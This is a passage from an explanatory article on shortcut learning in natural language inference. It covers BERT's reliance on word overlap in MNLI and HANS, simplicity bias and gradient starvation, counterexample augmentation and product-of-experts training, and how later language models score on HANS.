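The first step therefore moves the weights in the ratio 2.4 to 1. When the cues conflict, the new margin is −3.1 times the step size (−3 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.5 = −3.1), so the model gets every such item wrong. It gets all the others right, for an accuracy of 90%, although a cue that would give 100% was available from the start.

The overlap feature outweighs the other because it is large. If both features had size 1, the first step would move the weights in the ratio 0.8 to 1, and the model would get every item right. It fails on the conflicting items once the overlap feature is larger than about 1.12. In a real network, a large feature corresponds to a cue that stands out in the model's representation of the text. Shared words probably stand out in this way, since a model can detect them without working out who did what to whom.

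### What longer training can change

In this example, further training solves the problem. As the model becomes confident about the items where the cues agree, those items affect each step less, while the errors on the conflicting items continue to affect it as much. With a step size of 0.1, the model gets worse on the conflicting items for about 20 steps, then improves, and gets them all right after about 100 steps.

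The shortcut still delays learning of the true cue. After 20 steps, the true cue's weight is about 0.5, compared with 0.8 without the overlap feature. The overlap feature accounts for most items, which removes much of the error from which the model would have learned the true cue. Researchers call this effect *gradient starvation*. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises the original result as showing that the stronger one feature is, the less the trained network responds to another.

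The recovery also depends on having conflicting items in the training data. Without them, the weights would stay in the ratio 3 to 1, and the model would get every conflicting test item wrong however long it trained. MNLI is closer to this case because it has so few conflicting items. But the comparison is only approximate, because a network such as BERT can also change its features during training, and less than 1% of MNLI pairs have complete word overlap.

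A large language model may not follow one rule consistently when its training data fit two equally well. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples with two input numbers. In every example, the answer equaled both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. When the two rules gave different answers in the test, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

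### Simplicity bias and its possible causes

The example is a case of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them. *Position* (2026), a review of research on how networks change during training, describes experiments in which networks learned the average difference between classes before they learned more complex statistics. Early in training, language models' predictions mainly reflect how common each word is.

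One explanation is the order in which gradient descent learns patterns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that in simple two-layer networks that start with small weights, gradient descent learns the main patterns in the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and the time each takes is inversely proportional to its strength. An idealised version of Muon, a newer training method, learns them all at the same speed, so this form of the bias depends on the method. Losing the bias is not necessarily an advantage, because the paper cites evidence that faster learning can also make a network rely more on spurious features.

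Other research suggests that gradient descent is not the only reason networks prefer simple solutions. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* describes a finding that networks trained without gradients also prefer them, possibly because many more weight settings produce simple solutions than complex ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that even untrained networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. *Position* raises the possibility that networks just learn whatever is most common, which happens to be simple. These explanations are hard to separate for shared words in MNLI, because the cue is simple and much more common than its exceptions.

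In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict when a learner should abandon a shortcut. They treat learning as compression, where the aim is to minimize the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed where the rule is wrong. A more complex rule is worth using only when there is enough data that it shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the rule. In their experiments on partly synthetic data, networks moved from simple to complex features in the predicted order.

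This reasoning gives a rough idea of how little a model gains on MNLI by learning word order. Of the 2,419 pairs with complete word overlap, 10.8% are exceptions. Recording which ones takes about 0.49 bits per pair, or about 1,200 bits in total, so a rule based on grammar would be worth learning only if it added less than that to the model's description. That limit is about two lines of text, which is very little for a network with no knowledge of grammar. BERT already has much of that knowledge, so it may need only a small change, which could be why some of the 100 runs did much better than others.

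People also tend to learn a simple rule before its exceptions, as participants in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) usually did when they saw ordinary and exceptional items in mixed order. Those already following the simple rule were more likely to move on to the rule with its exceptions (30.4%) than those using another strategy (11.5%).

### Adding counterexamples

If models learn the shortcut because exceptions are rare, adding more exceptions to the training data should help. When McCoy and colleagues introduced HANS, they tested this by adding 30,000 pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size. These pairs came from the same 30 templates as the HANS test pairs, but none were identical to them. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score hardly changed (84.4% against 84.1%).

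BERT could have achieved this by learning the templates, so the researchers also trained five versions of it, each without six of the 30 templates, so that every template was left out once. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, calculated from the published results for each template.

| | Training on MNLI only | With counterexamples from other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis does not follow | 12 | 56 |
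| Hypothesis follows | 98 | 73 |

Counterexamples thus helped with new kinds of sentences, but the model also began to reject many hypotheses that do follow. Accuracy across all 30 templates rose only from 55% to 64%, and results varied widely between templates. On pairs that swap subject and object, BERT improved from 0% to 100% without training on that template. On passive sentences whose hypothesis does follow, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors", it fell from 100% to 0%. The training data still contained passive sentences whose hypothesis does not follow, so BERT had probably learned to reject any hypothesis with a passive premise.

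They also tested BERT on an outside set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. When the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, the full set of counterexamples raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on long pairs.

PAWS gives similar results. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the Quora training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs stayed at 90.5%. Part of this gain could come from a new shortcut. Since 69% of the PAWS pairs are not paraphrases, a model that always rejects pairs with the same words would score 69%. Two older networks reached only 66.5% and 67.4% after the same training, so they may have learned little more than to reject such pairs. BERT scored 16 points above the 69% baseline, which suggests that it learned something about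 word order.

The improvement carried over only partly to PAWS pairs made from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues tested DIIN, a smaller network, on these pairs and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing would score about 44%. DIIN scored 46.0% after training on Quora alone, 70.5% with PAWS pairs from Quora, and 92.9% with PAWS pairs from Wikipedia.

### Giving less weight to items the shortcut solves

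Another group of methods leaves the data unchanged and reduces the influence of items that the shortcut already solves. In *product-of-experts* training, one model learns to predict the label from the shortcut alone. The main model trains alongside it, and the loss depends on their combined prediction:

p(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_shortcut(label).

Only the main model is used for testing. In the example with two cues, suppose the shortcut model gives a probability of 0.9 to the label that the overlap suggests. While the main model's weights are still zero, the combined error is 0.1 where the cues agree and 0.9 where they conflict. The average pushes in the first step are then

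for w₁: 3 × (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 0

for w₂: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The method can overcorrect. The main model at first learns only the true cue, but the overlap weight then becomes negative, so the model begins to treat shared words as evidence against entailment.

To use it, researchers must first know what the shortcut is. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a search method in which a language model suggests possible shortcuts and statistical tests filter them. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the hypothesis never follows from the premise.

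| Training | MNLI | HANS | HANS, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 52.4 | 9.5 |
| Product of experts, single words as shortcuts | 84.0 | 60.5 | 40.1 |
| Product of experts, shortcuts found by UNMASK | 83.7 | 63.8 | 54.3 |

The average of 54.3% is much higher than with ordinary training, but it comes from three runs with a standard deviation of about 19 points. The comparison between the two product-of-experts versions is even weaker, because the single-word version was run with only one random seed. Even the model with the best overall HANS score, 63.8%, gets more than a third of the pairs wrong. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also finds that models trained this way still have trouble with negation, numbers and the way word meanings combine.

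Describing the right rule in words can help when the data do not reveal it. In the arithmetic experiment, Gao and colleagues told the model during training which of the two numbers to use, but left this instruction out of the test. Adding the instruction to each training prompt gave accuracies of only 54.2% for the first number and 51.6% for the second. Accuracy rose to 96.3% and 100% when they also penalised the model for producing the training answer when the prompt described the wrong rule.

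The same method was less effective on a task closer to real use. The model had to choose a diagnosis from a case description. Some descriptions included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time in training. When the test suggestions were misleading, accuracy was 37.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 45.2% with the new method. Without any suggestion, the new method's accuracy was 68.2%, so misleading suggestions still lowered it by 23 points.

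### Language models since BERT

BERT's scores are now mainly of historical interest, since later models did better on MNLI. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, list accuracies of 90.2% for RoBERTa, 91.1% for DeBERTa and 92.2% for T5, all of which had learned from large amounts of text before training on MNLI. Those gains do not show that the models stopped relying on shared words, because MNLI contains few of the pairs that could reveal whether they had.

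General-purpose language models can attempt the task without training on MNLI, so they may not have learned its shortcuts. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight such models in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, using either instructions alone or instructions with three random MNLI examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the models. The HANS columns cover only pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

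| Model | MNLI examples in the prompt | MNLI | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 83.9 | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0 | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 3 | 77.9 | 92.9 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 | 57.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

GPT-4 made no errors on the word-overlap pairs that BERT had failed on, but it missed about a quarter of the subsequence pairs. With three MNLI examples, Llama 2 70B began predicting entailment for nearly every HANS pair. Its MNLI score stayed the same, so again that score alone would not have revealed the change.

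Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in these two settings. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found instead that larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral did better on HANS, and that examples in the prompt helped considerably. The two studies used different models and prompts, and the choice of examples may also matter. Madaan and colleagues seem to have taken the examples from each benchmark, so their HANS prompts could include pairs that break the rules, and such pairs are very rare in MNLI. They also found almost no HANS text in the training data of two models they had trained themselves, so contamination probably doesn't explain those models' scores.

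More recent results depend heavily on the prompt. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report that GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. When they added a diagram-like description of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. They found that the descriptions exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made the model answer "does not follow" more often. Models tend to accept too many hypotheses on HANS, so this change can raise their scores even if they understand the sentences no better.

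*C2PO* (2025) reports only 65.1% on HANS for GPT-4, far below the average of about 90% implied by Yuan and colleagues' results. The paper's own model, trained to avoid shortcuts, scored 99.6% on HANS but only 65.9% on MNLI, where GPT-4 scored 80.1%. The two models have different origins, so the training may not explain the whole difference on MNLI. Still, a model can clearly score very high on HANS and have a poor grasp of the wider task.

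No HANS scores seem to be available for the leading models of 2026, which would probably do much better than GPT-4. Developers now rarely report results on inference corpora, according to Dikaios and colleagues, who tested five small open models on MNLI and two other datasets but not on HANS. Related tests from 2025 suggest that wording still affected the performance of models at that time. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), models tended to be less accurate on inference pairs with fewer shared words, although those pairs may also have been harder.

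Some errors on HANS may come less from shortcuts than from sentences that are hard to parse. One of its subsequence templates produces sentences such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", in which a reader may at first think the actors presented the doctors. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) reports that all the language models tested were worse at paraphrasing such sentences than clearer versions. People misread them too. In an experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin.
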